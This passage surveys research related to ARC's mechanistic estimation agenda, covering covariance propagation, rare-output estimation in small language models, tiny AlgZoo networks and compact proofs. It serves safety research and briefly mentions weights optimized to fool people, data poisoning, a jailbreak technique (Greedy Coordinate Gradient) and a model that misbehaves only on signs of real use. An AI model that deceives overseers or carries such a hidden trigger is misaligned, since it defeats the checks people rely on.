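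### Why ARC treats data and weights differently

Learning about the data from samples seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Winer answers that gradient descent has optimized the weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature this way. No analysis of weights could reveal how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice, so someone has to count the requests. Winer makes one exception, for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.

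The exception may be larger than that, because some of a deployed model's inputs come from people trying to make it misbehave or from other AI systems. Those inputs are also the product of optimization, and they may be rare in the examples used for fitting.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a post criticizing the organization's plans, a former ARC researcher also questioned what counts as a fact about the data. If an explanation can start from the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", it might equally start from the claim that a model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. In a 2026 comment under the post, an ARC researcher replied that explanations should start from the simplest facts available. The first statement is simple, while the second is about as complicated as the model. The researcher proposed learning roughly the same facts about the world that the model has learned, and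 scoring them by how well they predict the data.

ARC has not tried this on any network, and Winer writes that it has spent very little time on the problem. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano lists methods for models trained on real data among ARC's most ambitious goals. The reason given in the 2026 comment for leaving them until later is that, if ARC fails, it will probably also fail in settings with no unknown data, such as a Python interpreter. Earlier, under the same post, another commenter from ARC agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem and thought both parts were worth working on in parallel to some extent.

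## Estimators tried on small trained networks

Researchers in several fields have tested methods related to cumulant propagation on trained networks. The earliest tests come from work on uncertainty, which studies how noise in a network's input affects its output. Later tests, by ARC and people who have worked there, used networks ranging from 12 weights to small language models.

### Propagating noise through a network

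An engineer with a noisy sensor may want to know how much the noise can change a network's output. The input is then a Gaussian centered on the sensor's reading. Gast and Roth's *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (2018) passed a mean and a variance for each neuron from layer to layer, ignoring the covariances between neurons. Wright, Nakahira and Moura added the covariances in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024), using an infinite series in powers of the covariance between two pre-activations. They proposed the method for checking how robust a trained network is to noise and for training networks that estimate their own uncertainty. The K = 2 algorithm of Wu and colleagues keeps the first term of this series.

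Ignoring covariances can produce large errors when neurons carry the same information. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a hidden layer in which all m neurons copy the input and the output is their average. The output equals the input, so it has the same variance, but a method that treats the neurons as independent divides that variance by m. For a layer of width 400, the resulting estimate is 400 times too small.

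Kuang and Lin replaced the series with exact formulas for the mean and covariance of a layer whose pre-activations are Gaussian. The formulas cover ReLU and four other activation functions, as well as residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output. They fix one of the failures that training causes. In the earlier example of a layer of width 10,000 with a rank-one change, they would give the correct variance for the next-layer neuron, 1.32 instead of 0.68. But they would still approximate the neuron as Gaussian, and so leave out its third cumulant.

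Kuang and Lin tested their method on 36 networks, 16 of them trained, with three inputs and one output. Each had either 5 hidden layers of width 400 or 20 of width 100. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the estimated mean and variance are both right. For Gaussian inputs with variance 100, linearization, which replaces the network with a straight-line approximation, had a median error about 340 times that of their method. For inputs with variance 0.01, their method was still more accurate in all 32 cases where linearization gave a finite result.

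These results contain little information about training. The ratios pool trained and untrained networks, and the trained networks were fitted to only ten random input–output pairs, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. A network with more than 640,000 weights probably has to change very little to fit ten random pairs, which contain no pattern to learn.

The ratios also compare one approximation with another, not with sampling given the same running time. On the wide residual networks, Kuang and Lin's method took 88 milliseconds, while running 65,536 inputs took 1.79 seconds. About 3,200 inputs could be run in 88 milliseconds, so the method would have to be more accurate than an estimate from that many samples to beat sampling.

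Kuang and Lin also tested their formulas on Bayesian neural networks trained on real data. Each weight in such a network is a Gaussian random variable, and training adjusts its mean and variance. They trained networks with one hidden layer on eleven public datasets and used a million random draws of the weights to find the true spread of the predictions. In the two cases they highlight, their formulas were more accurate than the series of Wright and colleagues at every length from one to five terms. However, the weights are independent Gaussians by design, even after training, so the experiment keeps much of the independence that ordinary training removes.

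A network trained against an estimate can learn to compensate for errors in the formula, so Kuang and Lin trained on samples instead of their own formulas. Suppose a model's output is a·Z, where Z is standard normal, and a faulty formula gives the variance as 2a instead of a². If the target variance is 1, training on the formula sets a to ½. The formula then gives a variance of 1, but the real variance is ¼. Fischer and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their trained weights in an ordinary network.

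### Why noise around one input is easier

Over a small enough range, a smooth function is close to a straight line, and a linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian. So a network that receives one input plus a little Gaussian noise is much easier to analyze than one that receives every possible input. Kuang and Lin proved that for smooth activation functions, the error of exact moment matching falls at least as fast as the square of the noise variance as the noise shrinks. The error of linearization generally falls only in proportion to the variance. The theorem applies to any fixed weights, trained or random, though its constants depend on them.

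With ReLU, the key quantity is the number of neurons the noise can switch on or off. Take a typical input to a random network of width 256 and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate. The noise moves each first-layer pre-activation by about 0.14, while the pre-activations have a typical size of 1.4. Only about 16% of the neurons are within 0.28 (two standard deviations) of their switching point, and the rest behave almost exactly linearly. Over the whole input distribution, by contrast, every neuron in that layer is active for half the inputs.

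The same difference appears in the trained neuron from the earlier worked example, Y = (z² − 1)/√2. Over the whole distribution of z, sampling takes about 210 runs to estimate the average of ReLU(Y) more accurately than the Gaussian estimate does. If z instead stays close to 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the skewness of Y drops from 2.83 to 0.30 and sampling takes about 180,000 runs, even though the weights are the same. An estimator can therefore work well for small noise in a trained network and still fail on the average ARC wants, which covers everything the network might receive.

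### Training a student against a mechanistic estimate

The distillation experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the algorithm works unchanged on trained networks, because it applies covariance propagation to a student network while gradient descent is changing its weights. The student and the random teacher both had 16 inputs, 16 outputs and four hidden layers, but the hidden layers had width 8 in the student and 16 in the teacher. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs over Gaussian inputs.

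To calculate the loss without samples, the researchers treated the two networks as a single network that receives the same input twice. Covariance propagation then gives the means, variances and covariance of a teacher output A and the matching student output B, and the loss follows from

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

For comparison, they trained a student in the ordinary way on batches of 36 random inputs, which took a similar amount of computation per step. Both students trained for 256 steps, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. Both learned to match some of the teacher's behavior, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

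Besides the lack of guarantees for partly trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference between bias and noise may also explain the gap. A loss estimated from 36 inputs is noisy, but the errors at different steps are independent and partly cancel. The mechanistic estimate has no noise, but its errors can point in the same direction at every step. Ordinary training used 9,216 inputs over the whole run, so a persistent bias should be compared with the noise in an average over thousands of inputs, not just 36.

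The way the algorithm compares two networks may add to the bias. Its shortcut for the covariance of two different neurons works when covariances are small, but a good student's neurons are strongly correlated with its teacher's. In an extreme case, a student with one hidden layer is an exact copy of its teacher. The covariance between a neuron and its copy after ReLU is then 0.68, but the algorithm gives 0.5. It therefore estimates the loss as a little over half the variance of the output, although the true loss is zero. Kuang and Lin's exact formula would remove this error.

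The gap could therefore come from the persistent bias, the covariance shortcut, training, or the narrowness of the networks. Repeating the experiment with exact covariances and recording the estimate's error at each step would separate some of these explanations. Making the networks much wider is harder, because the student's task can become difficult to learn when the teacher is much larger, as Wu and colleagues found.

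### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton studied fully trained models and probabilities too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. They used three transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. Given an input, each model computes a score, called a logit, for each of 48,262 tokens, and in this study it always output the token with the highest logit. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token.

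The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish words. Wu and Hilton fixed some tokens and drew the rest independently of one another, so the text was mostly meaningless, but the probability of any input was easy to calculate. They tested two methods that use importance sampling and two that they call activation extrapolation.

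Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare event is more common, then weights each result to correct for the change. Suppose a model outputs the target only when two particular words appear in two particular positions, and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The event has a probability of one in a million. If the sampler picks each of these words half the time, a quarter of its inputs trigger the event. Each of those inputs gets a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004, and a quarter of 0.000004 is one in a million. A few dozen runs are enough for a reasonable estimate.

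The difficulty is finding a suitable distribution. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent. It uses the gradient of the target's logit to estimate how much each possible token would raise that logit on average, then increases the token's probability in line with that estimate. Because the gradients depend on the inputs, ITGIS repeats this calculation many times, each time sampling inputs from its latest distribution.

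Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together. It samples from a distribution that gives more weight to whole inputs on which the target's logit is high. This distribution cannot be sampled directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit each input with the right long-run frequency. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique for finding prompts that get around a model's safety training (jailbreaks).

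Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can estimate the probability of a target output without finding an input that produces it. It runs the model on n ordinary random inputs and, for each one, records the 512 numbers that the last matrix turns into logits. After rescaling these vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, it finds the shortest rescaled vector that would make the model output the target. It splits each recorded vector into a part along that vector's direction and a remainder. It then combines every part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, but sorting the parts makes it possible to count those that produce the target without checking each combination.

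Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on ordinary inputs, treats this gap as Gaussian, and extrapolates to the probability that the gap falls to zero or below.

Each method could call the model up to 65,536 times. For every model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities by running the model on 4.3 billion inputs. A one-in-a-billion token appears about four times in that many runs, so its measured probability is typically off by about 50%.

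Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This loss depends only on the ratio p/q and penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. An estimate of one tenth the true probability has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of ten times the true probability has a loss of 1.4. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several of the methods often gave, so they adjusted each method's outputs with a fitted curve that turned zeros into small positive numbers.

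The two importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, had a lower average loss than QLD, which had a lower loss than GLD. GLD did only slightly better than a constant chosen to minimize the loss, which stood in for ordinary sampling. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones, probably because the linear effects of single tokens explain less of a larger model's behavior. The ranking stayed the same when Wu and Hilton scored the methods by squared error in the logarithms of their estimates.

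### Why importance sampling won

All four methods run the model on sampled inputs, so none of them is mechanistic by ARC's rule. They differ in what they assume about the model. Importance sampling needs no assumption about how activations behave, because it checks the model's real output on every input it tries and its weights correct exactly for the change of distribution. But it has to find inputs that trigger the event, and gradients made this search manageable for short inputs of independent tokens.

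QLD's independence assumption can be false in a trained network, because uncorrelated quantities are not always independent. Suppose that two features of the activations each equal +1 on 0.1% of inputs, −1 on another 0.1%, and 0 on the rest, but are never both nonzero. Their correlation is zero. Recombining them as if they were independent gives a probability of one in a million that both equal +1, although this never happens.

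The Gaussian approximation did even worse. Hilton explains in *Low probability estimation* that the team first modeled the logits as Gaussian, but a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the distribution did not describe its tails. The useful idea in QLD was splitting the vectors into two parts. A version of QLD that treated one of the parts as Gaussian did worse than the version that used the sampled values.

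Wu and colleagues got a different result on random networks. Their rare-event test included a method similar to GLD, which estimates the mean and variance of a pre-activation from samples and extrapolates with a Gaussian. It did better than plain sampling for events too rare to appear in the samples, and better than always answering zero, but worse than cumulant propagation. This suggests that Gaussian tails describe random MLPs better than they describe trained transformers. The comparison is loose because the architectures differ and the best constant is a harder baseline to beat than zero.

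The trial therefore bears on whether one tool, an assumption of independence, carries over to trained networks. It does not test cumulant propagation, because QLD uses only the model's last step. Hilton said that the methods ARC hopes to develop would make much more use of the intermediate layers.

Importance sampling must fail in some cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output. Searching for such an input is hopeless, but the probability of the output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains a hard-to-fake sign of real use could pose the same problem.

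Activation extrapolation may also be useful in training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training it to lower an estimate like QLD's would not require finding any bad inputs.

### Later work on rare outputs

In a follow-up to this study, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu object that Wu and Hilton used true probabilities to fit the curve that adjusts each method's outputs, since nobody would have those probabilities in practice. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero, so part of its lead may depend on the adjustment. They also found that QLD tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, which they attribute to its assumption of independence.

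Their own method still works with the activations just before the last matrix. It fits them with a distribution that has heavier tails than a Gaussian, then approaches the rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the simulated activations that come closest to producing the target, copies them and changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy back outside that stage's cutoff. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. Twenty stages that each keep half would give a probability of about one in a million, although no single stage involves a rare event.

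With a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD could do better when the loss penalized underestimates heavily, because it mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer QLD for that reason. Their own method avoids assuming independence, but its accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real activations in a region where there are no samples to check it. ARC turned to random MLPs after the language-model study.

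### Deduction–projection estimators for small classifiers

Gabriel Wu, who carried out the language-model study with Hilton, also tried a more mechanistic method on much smaller trained networks. Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), studies deduction–projection estimators, the general design behind cumulant propagation. After each exact step, such an estimator replaces the result with the closest member of a simpler family, chosen without using samples.

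In covariance propagation, the simpler family is the set of all Gaussians. The Gaussian closest to a distribution by KL divergence is the one with the same mean and covariance. An estimator could instead use a richer family, such as mixtures of Gaussians.

The thesis applies this idea to recurrent networks that read n numbers one at a time and have to identify the position of the second largest. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians. A network with d hidden neurons has d + d² + nd weights, or 24 when n = 4 and d = 3. ARC later used the same task and architecture for some of the models in *AlgZoo*.

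Networks this small cannot learn the task perfectly, and ordinary training does not directly maximize accuracy. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes whether the answer to a given input is right, so the gradient of accuracy measured on samples is zero. Developers therefore usually minimize cross-entropy, a smooth loss that falls as the network gives the correct answer a higher probability. But the average accuracy over all inputs does change smoothly with the weights, so an estimator that calculates it from the weights provides a gradient for training.

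For n = 3, Gabriel Wu found a way to calculate the accuracy exactly. For a fixed set of active ReLUs, the network is linear, so the inputs it answers correctly form a set of cones with their tips at the origin. Each cone cuts a polygon out of a sphere, and a classical theorem gives the polygon's area from its angles. The accuracy is the fraction of the sphere's area that these polygons cover. With d = 3, there are 512 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs and six choices of the largest and second-largest inputs, so the calculation covers up to 3,072 cones.

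In the thesis, five networks of each size were first trained on cross-entropy until they stopped improving, and the most accurate of each size was kept. For n = 3 and d = 3, further training on the exact accuracy raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%. Training instead on sigmoid separation, a sampled loss designed to approximate accuracy, raised it by 0.93 percentage points, compared with 1.58 for the exact calculation. But training on the exact accuracy was unstable. After about 300 steps, accuracy fell quickly to 83.1% and took a while to recover.

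The exact method does not extend to larger n, because there is no general formula for the size of such a cone in higher dimensions and the number of cones grows exponentially. Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning (GMHP) approximates both parts of the calculation. It starts with a separate Gaussian for each choice of which inputs are largest and second-largest, and at every ReLU it splits each Gaussian into an active and an inactive case. It calculates the probability, mean and covariance of each case and treats that case as Gaussian again. After each split, it keeps only the 10,000 most probable cases. At the end, it estimates how often the correct answer has the highest logit in each remaining case.

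GMHP is known to give a positive estimate for an empty cone, because a Gaussian gives every region some probability. Its estimate also depends on the order in which it applies the constraints. Even so, the estimates were accurate enough to be useful for training. Across 16 network sizes, with n from 4 to 8 and d from 3 to 6, further training on GMHP usually gave higher accuracy than the cross-entropy baseline. Sigmoid separation usually did better still, although GMHP gave higher accuracy at some sizes, including n = 4 and d = 3.

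The comparison with cross-entropy is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the starting networks had already converged on a different objective and any good substitute for accuracy might have improved them. Sigmoid separation is the fairer comparison, since it also aims at accuracy but uses about a million samples per step. The thesis measured the networks' accuracy after training but didn't compare GMHP's error with that of sampling at equal compute, so the results don't show whether GMHP met the matching sampling principle.

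GMHP comes closest to testing whether an estimator that receives advice works on trained networks, but a person supplied the advice in advance. Gabriel Wu describes such insights as "hard-coded" into the estimator. GMHP has the definition of the task built in and splits the inputs to suit it. It also relies on the networks being small, whereas cumulant propagation relies on them being wide. A network with n = 8 and d = 6 has only 90 weights but about 16 quadrillion possible cases, of which GMHP keeps 10,000.

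## Tiny trained models analysed weight by weight

Gabriel Wu's estimators apply the same procedure to every network. ARC's researchers have also studied small trained networks one at a time, working out what each network's weights do and then using that knowledge to estimate its accuracy. In January 2026 ARC released these networks as *AlgZoo*, a set of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Language models can easily do the same tasks, so ARC considers fully understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

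ARC has spent the longest on the task and architecture from Gabriel Wu's thesis, in which a recurrent network reads n numbers and finds the position of the second largest. The network's d hidden neurons all start at zero. When it reads a number x, it updates the list h of neuron values by

h_new = ReLU(A·h_old + b·x)

where A is a d × d table of weights and b is a list of d weights. It uses the same A and b at every step. After the last number, another table of weights turns h into n scores, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The inputs are again standard Gaussians.

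### A network with 10 weights

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's network for this case has two neurons and 10 weights, and it gets about 1 input in 13,000 wrong.

ARC also built a perfect version by hand. Its first neuron ends up holding x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and its second does the same for x₀ − x₁. For the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, then 0 and 2 after the second. The output layer then scores the second position higher, which is correct because 1 is the smaller number.

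The trained network follows the same plan with slightly different weights. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so ARC first rescaled the neurons to have input weights of exactly +1 and −1. If x₀ is positive, the neurons then finish with the values

ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀) and ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁)

where p and r are the sizes of two recurrent weights. Both are 1 in the perfect network. In the trained one, p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. When x₁ is below p·x₀, only the second neuron is active, and the network correctly picks x₁ as the smaller number. When x₁ is above r·x₀, only the first is active, and the network correctly picks x₀.

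Between those limits both neurons are active, and the output layer weighs one against the other. With weights u for the first neuron and v for the second, the network picks x₁ as the smaller number when

(up + vr)·x₀ > (u + v)·x₁

This is the right test only if the two coefficients are equal. In the trained network they agree to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. Negative values of x₀ add three more regions with the same pattern.

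The error rate then follows from geometry. If each pair of inputs is a point in the plane, the mistakes fill two thin wedges along the line x₀ = x₁, each with an angle of about 1/2¹² radians. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is 2/2¹² divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling takes about 13,000 runs on average to find one mistake. The same algebra gives the accuracy of any network with this pattern of signs and sizes, including one produced by another training run.

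### Counting surprise in bits

A good estimate does not prove that an explanation is complete, since checking every case would also produce a good estimate. ARC therefore has a second standard, surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves over. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

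The first term counts how many times the explanation "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behavior still is given the explanation. Both are in bits, and a coincidence with probability 1 in 2ᵇ counts as b bits.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with 8 inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip that happened to come up TRUE, which leaves 256 bits to explain. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, remain. Half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other half, gate by gate. Checking this takes 23 bits in all and leaves nothing to explain, because the OR of a statement and its negation is always true.

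ARC considers its understanding of a network full when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. For the 10-weight network, checking the signs of all the weights and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger than 1 takes 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in the four regions with one active neuron takes another 4. In each of the other two regions, the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹, a coincidence worth 11 bits. The total is about 40 bits. (The 4 bits may be double counting, because by the algebra above those comparisons repeat the ones between the recurrent weights and 1.)

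ARC finds it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of optimization, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. Nobody has measured that number separately, so the match is a judgment. The method worked here but would not extend to deeper networks, because it checks linear regions one by one and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The bits of surprise would soon exceed the size of the weights, which is an upper limit on the bits of optimization.

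### A network with 32 weights

ARC's next model has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC considered even this model too deep to check region by region, so George Robinson and Jacob Hilton looked for symmetries that would let one calculation cover several regions.

A symmetry reduces the work of checking the perfect two-neuron network. Changing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of the two neurons, which swaps the two scores. It also changes which answer is correct, because the smaller input becomes the larger one. So if the network works for all positive x₀, it also works for all negative x₀.

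The symmetries of the 32-weight network are only approximate, so relying on them saves computation but introduces some error. Hilton wrote up two estimates that rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. When ARC tested the approach on noisy copies of the network, it roughly matched sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands the network by the standard of surprise accounting. The analysis was detailed enough for ARC to build a better network by hand that was 99.99% accurate.

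These two networks are the best evidence so far that a mechanistic estimate can match sampling on a trained network. However, people worked out the explanations, and ARC's principle requires an algorithm that finds them in about the time training takes.

### A network with 432 weights

The third network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of its neurons do. Two of them, neurons 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. When the network reads a number x, they change approximately as follows:

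neuron 2 becomes (neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Neuron 2 stores the previous maximum, and neuron 4 stores the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds it. If the network reads 1, 3 and 2, neuron 2 holds 0, then 1, then 3, and neuron 4 holds 1, then 2, then 0. The two values always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative.

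Neurons 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 6 holds the same quantity, but its maximum excludes the number just before the latest. The two values differ only if the excluded number is the largest so far, so together they carry information about where the maximum is. Neuron 1 combines the other four to leave out the number from one step earlier.

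ARC extended this pattern into a handmade 22-neuron network that computes a leave-one-out maximum for each of the ten positions and is 99% accurate. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected, so they do not split into small groups that a person can analyze separately.

Small errors also build up. Suppose a weight is 0.97 instead of 1, and the network uses it to carry a number through nine steps. Only 76% of the number is left at the end. The largest of ten standard Gaussian numbers is 1.54 on average, so it would shrink by about 0.37, slightly more than the average gap between the second- and third-largest numbers. ARC's descriptions of the five neurons are approximations of this kind, and they leave out the error.

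Most of the difficulty in estimating accuracy comes from those errors. Describing the network as correctly finding the second-largest number implies an accuracy of 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Sampling only about 20 runs gives a more accurate estimate. To compete with sampling, an estimate has to predict how often the network fails, which depends on the imperfections that a simplified description leaves out.

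Checking every region is also impractical. The network applies its 16 ReLUs ten times, which can create a great many regions, and its weights take up only 13,824 bits at 32 bits each. Even one bit of surprise per region would soon add up to more than that. ARC expects that a good estimate must combine knowledge of what neurons compute with the calculations by region and symmetry that worked on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of this work.

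### The open challenge

ARC has issued a public challenge to design a method that estimates this network's accuracy mechanistically and matches the mean squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation. The errors are averaged over noisy copies of the network or, preferably, over networks trained from different seeds. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough.

Two readers reported progress in the comments on ARC's post. One found that the values of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in those neurons, though only about 95% on some subsets of the data. The reader had fitted it to observed activations and only partly understood how the weights produce it.

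Martin Keane simplified the inputs by setting every number except the two largest to zero, and the network was right 100% of the time. On these inputs, the hidden values follow a spiral as the network processes the sequence, and the output layer converts the position along the spiral into a position in the sequence. A smaller shift in the hidden values, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Keane also found that the pattern of active ReLUs is quite stable after a large input, so the rest of the computation is nearly linear and can be analyzed with standard tools.

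The simplified inputs made the network much easier to study, but they removed its mistakes. The network errs on 4.7% of ordinary inputs, and these errors must involve the other eight numbers, so an explanation that ignores those numbers cannot predict the error rate. Hilton asked whether Keane could turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate by deriving the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied with the analysis of linear steps but was not sure that it met the request.

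About six months after the post, Hilton called the readers' progress "fairly marginal" and wrote that the challenge was not much closer to a solution. Hilton did not recall any other work aimed specifically at these networks, not counting ARC's more general research, which might still lead to a solution. Few people seem to have tried the challenge, so it is hard to apply Winer's warning sign of continued failure on simple examples.

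ARC has also considered a public contest on trained MLPs, like the one it ran on random networks. Hilton explained that such a contest is difficult to design because, once the organizers fix a way of producing trained networks, an entrant can train many of them in advance. The entrant can then fit a formula that predicts the average output from the weights. That formula would be hard for mechanistic methods to beat, even though it explains nothing. The same approach could work on the 432-weight challenge, since anyone can make noisy copies of the network or train new ones.

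### Proving accuracy instead of estimating it

Other researchers have turned their understanding of small trained networks into proofs. They write a program that takes a network's weights and returns a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The program could run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest, or it could always return zero, which is instant but useless. A good explanation of how the network works should make it possible to prove a high bound quickly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging interpretability research, notes that this test works on explanations from any source.

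Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with funding from ARC. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers learned to give larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and to copy the number that received the most. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

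There are about 17 million possible inputs, and checking them all took an estimated 140 trillion operations. Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by showing that if a network of this type is right on all the relevant sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences with four. The shorter proof took around 34 million operations and guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%.

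By relying more on what they had learned about the attention mechanism, they then cut the work to around 2 million operations. The best of these proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 70.2%. Others guaranteed between 67.5% and almost nothing, depending on how carefully they handled small error terms. The proofs provide certainty, which sampling cannot, but they are poor estimates of the true accuracy. Testing the model on 1,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate within about 0.1 percentage points.

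### The role of unstructured error

The guarantees became weaker because no explanation fits the weights exactly. Gross and colleagues approximated the part of the network that sets the attention levels with a rank-one term, whose singular value was about 620 times the next largest. The remainder was small and had no visible pattern. But when they made the same approximation separately in each of the matrices that produce this part, they had to allow for the worst way the remainders could combine. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

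Errors with random signs mostly cancel, as they do in a random network, but a proof must allow for the case where they all add together, unless that case can be ruled out. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't all add together, so ruling it out may take the full calculation.

Heuristic estimates avoid this difficulty by assuming that errors do not line up unless there is a known reason for them to. ARC argues that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks and that heuristic estimates should replace them. As a demonstration, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic estimator for the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. The estimator roughly follows the 95.3% proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy.

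This may be where methods for random networks are most useful on trained ones. An explanation would describe the structure, and a calculation would treat the rest as random. But the rest may only look random, like the small rank-one change to a wide layer. An estimate that assumes it cancels would then be wrong, with no warning. In the same situation, a proof would give a weak but true guarantee.

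### Explanations that fit only some training runs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested an explanation on 100 networks trained from different seeds. Each network had one hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. All of them were 100% accurate. According to the explanation, the neurons form groups whose combined output depends only on how a proposed answer differs from the correct one. An idealized network built this way behaves the same on every input, so the proof only has to check it on one input and then bound how much the real network differs from it.

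The average guarantee was 50.4%, because the proof guaranteed close to 100% for about half of the 100 networks and nothing for the rest. Many of the networks where it failed had learned a different arrangement. On the 55 networks that fitted the explanation, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. Proofs based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network guaranteed nothing for any of the 100.

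These networks had the same architecture, task and accuracy, and differed only in their random seeds. An explanation found in one would therefore be an unreliable guide to another. The failed proofs were useful because they showed which networks the researchers did not understand. But as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues point out, a weak guarantee can also come from a proof that uses unnecessarily loose bounds, so it is not strong evidence that an explanation is wrong.

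A person had to write each of these proofs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a network trained to represent the activations in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. Each layer's error bound is the previous layer's bound multiplied by the most that the current layer can stretch a difference, plus a new error. If every layer could triple a difference and added an error of 0.01, the bound would be 0.4 after four layers and about 33 after eight.

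For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, this procedure gave meaningful bounds within single MLP layers but none for the whole model. Much of the new error in each layer came from features that act on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for 30% of the total on average. Penalizing this overlap during training raised the share to 60%, and the crosscoder described the activations almost as well. The penalty reduces one source of error, but errors still multiply across layers.

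*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains guarantees for pretrained transformers by certifying only that an attention pattern found on one input persists under small changes to that input. The guarantee does not have to cover every input, but it provides no information about average accuracy, which the estimators are meant to estimate.

### Narrow networks and wide ones

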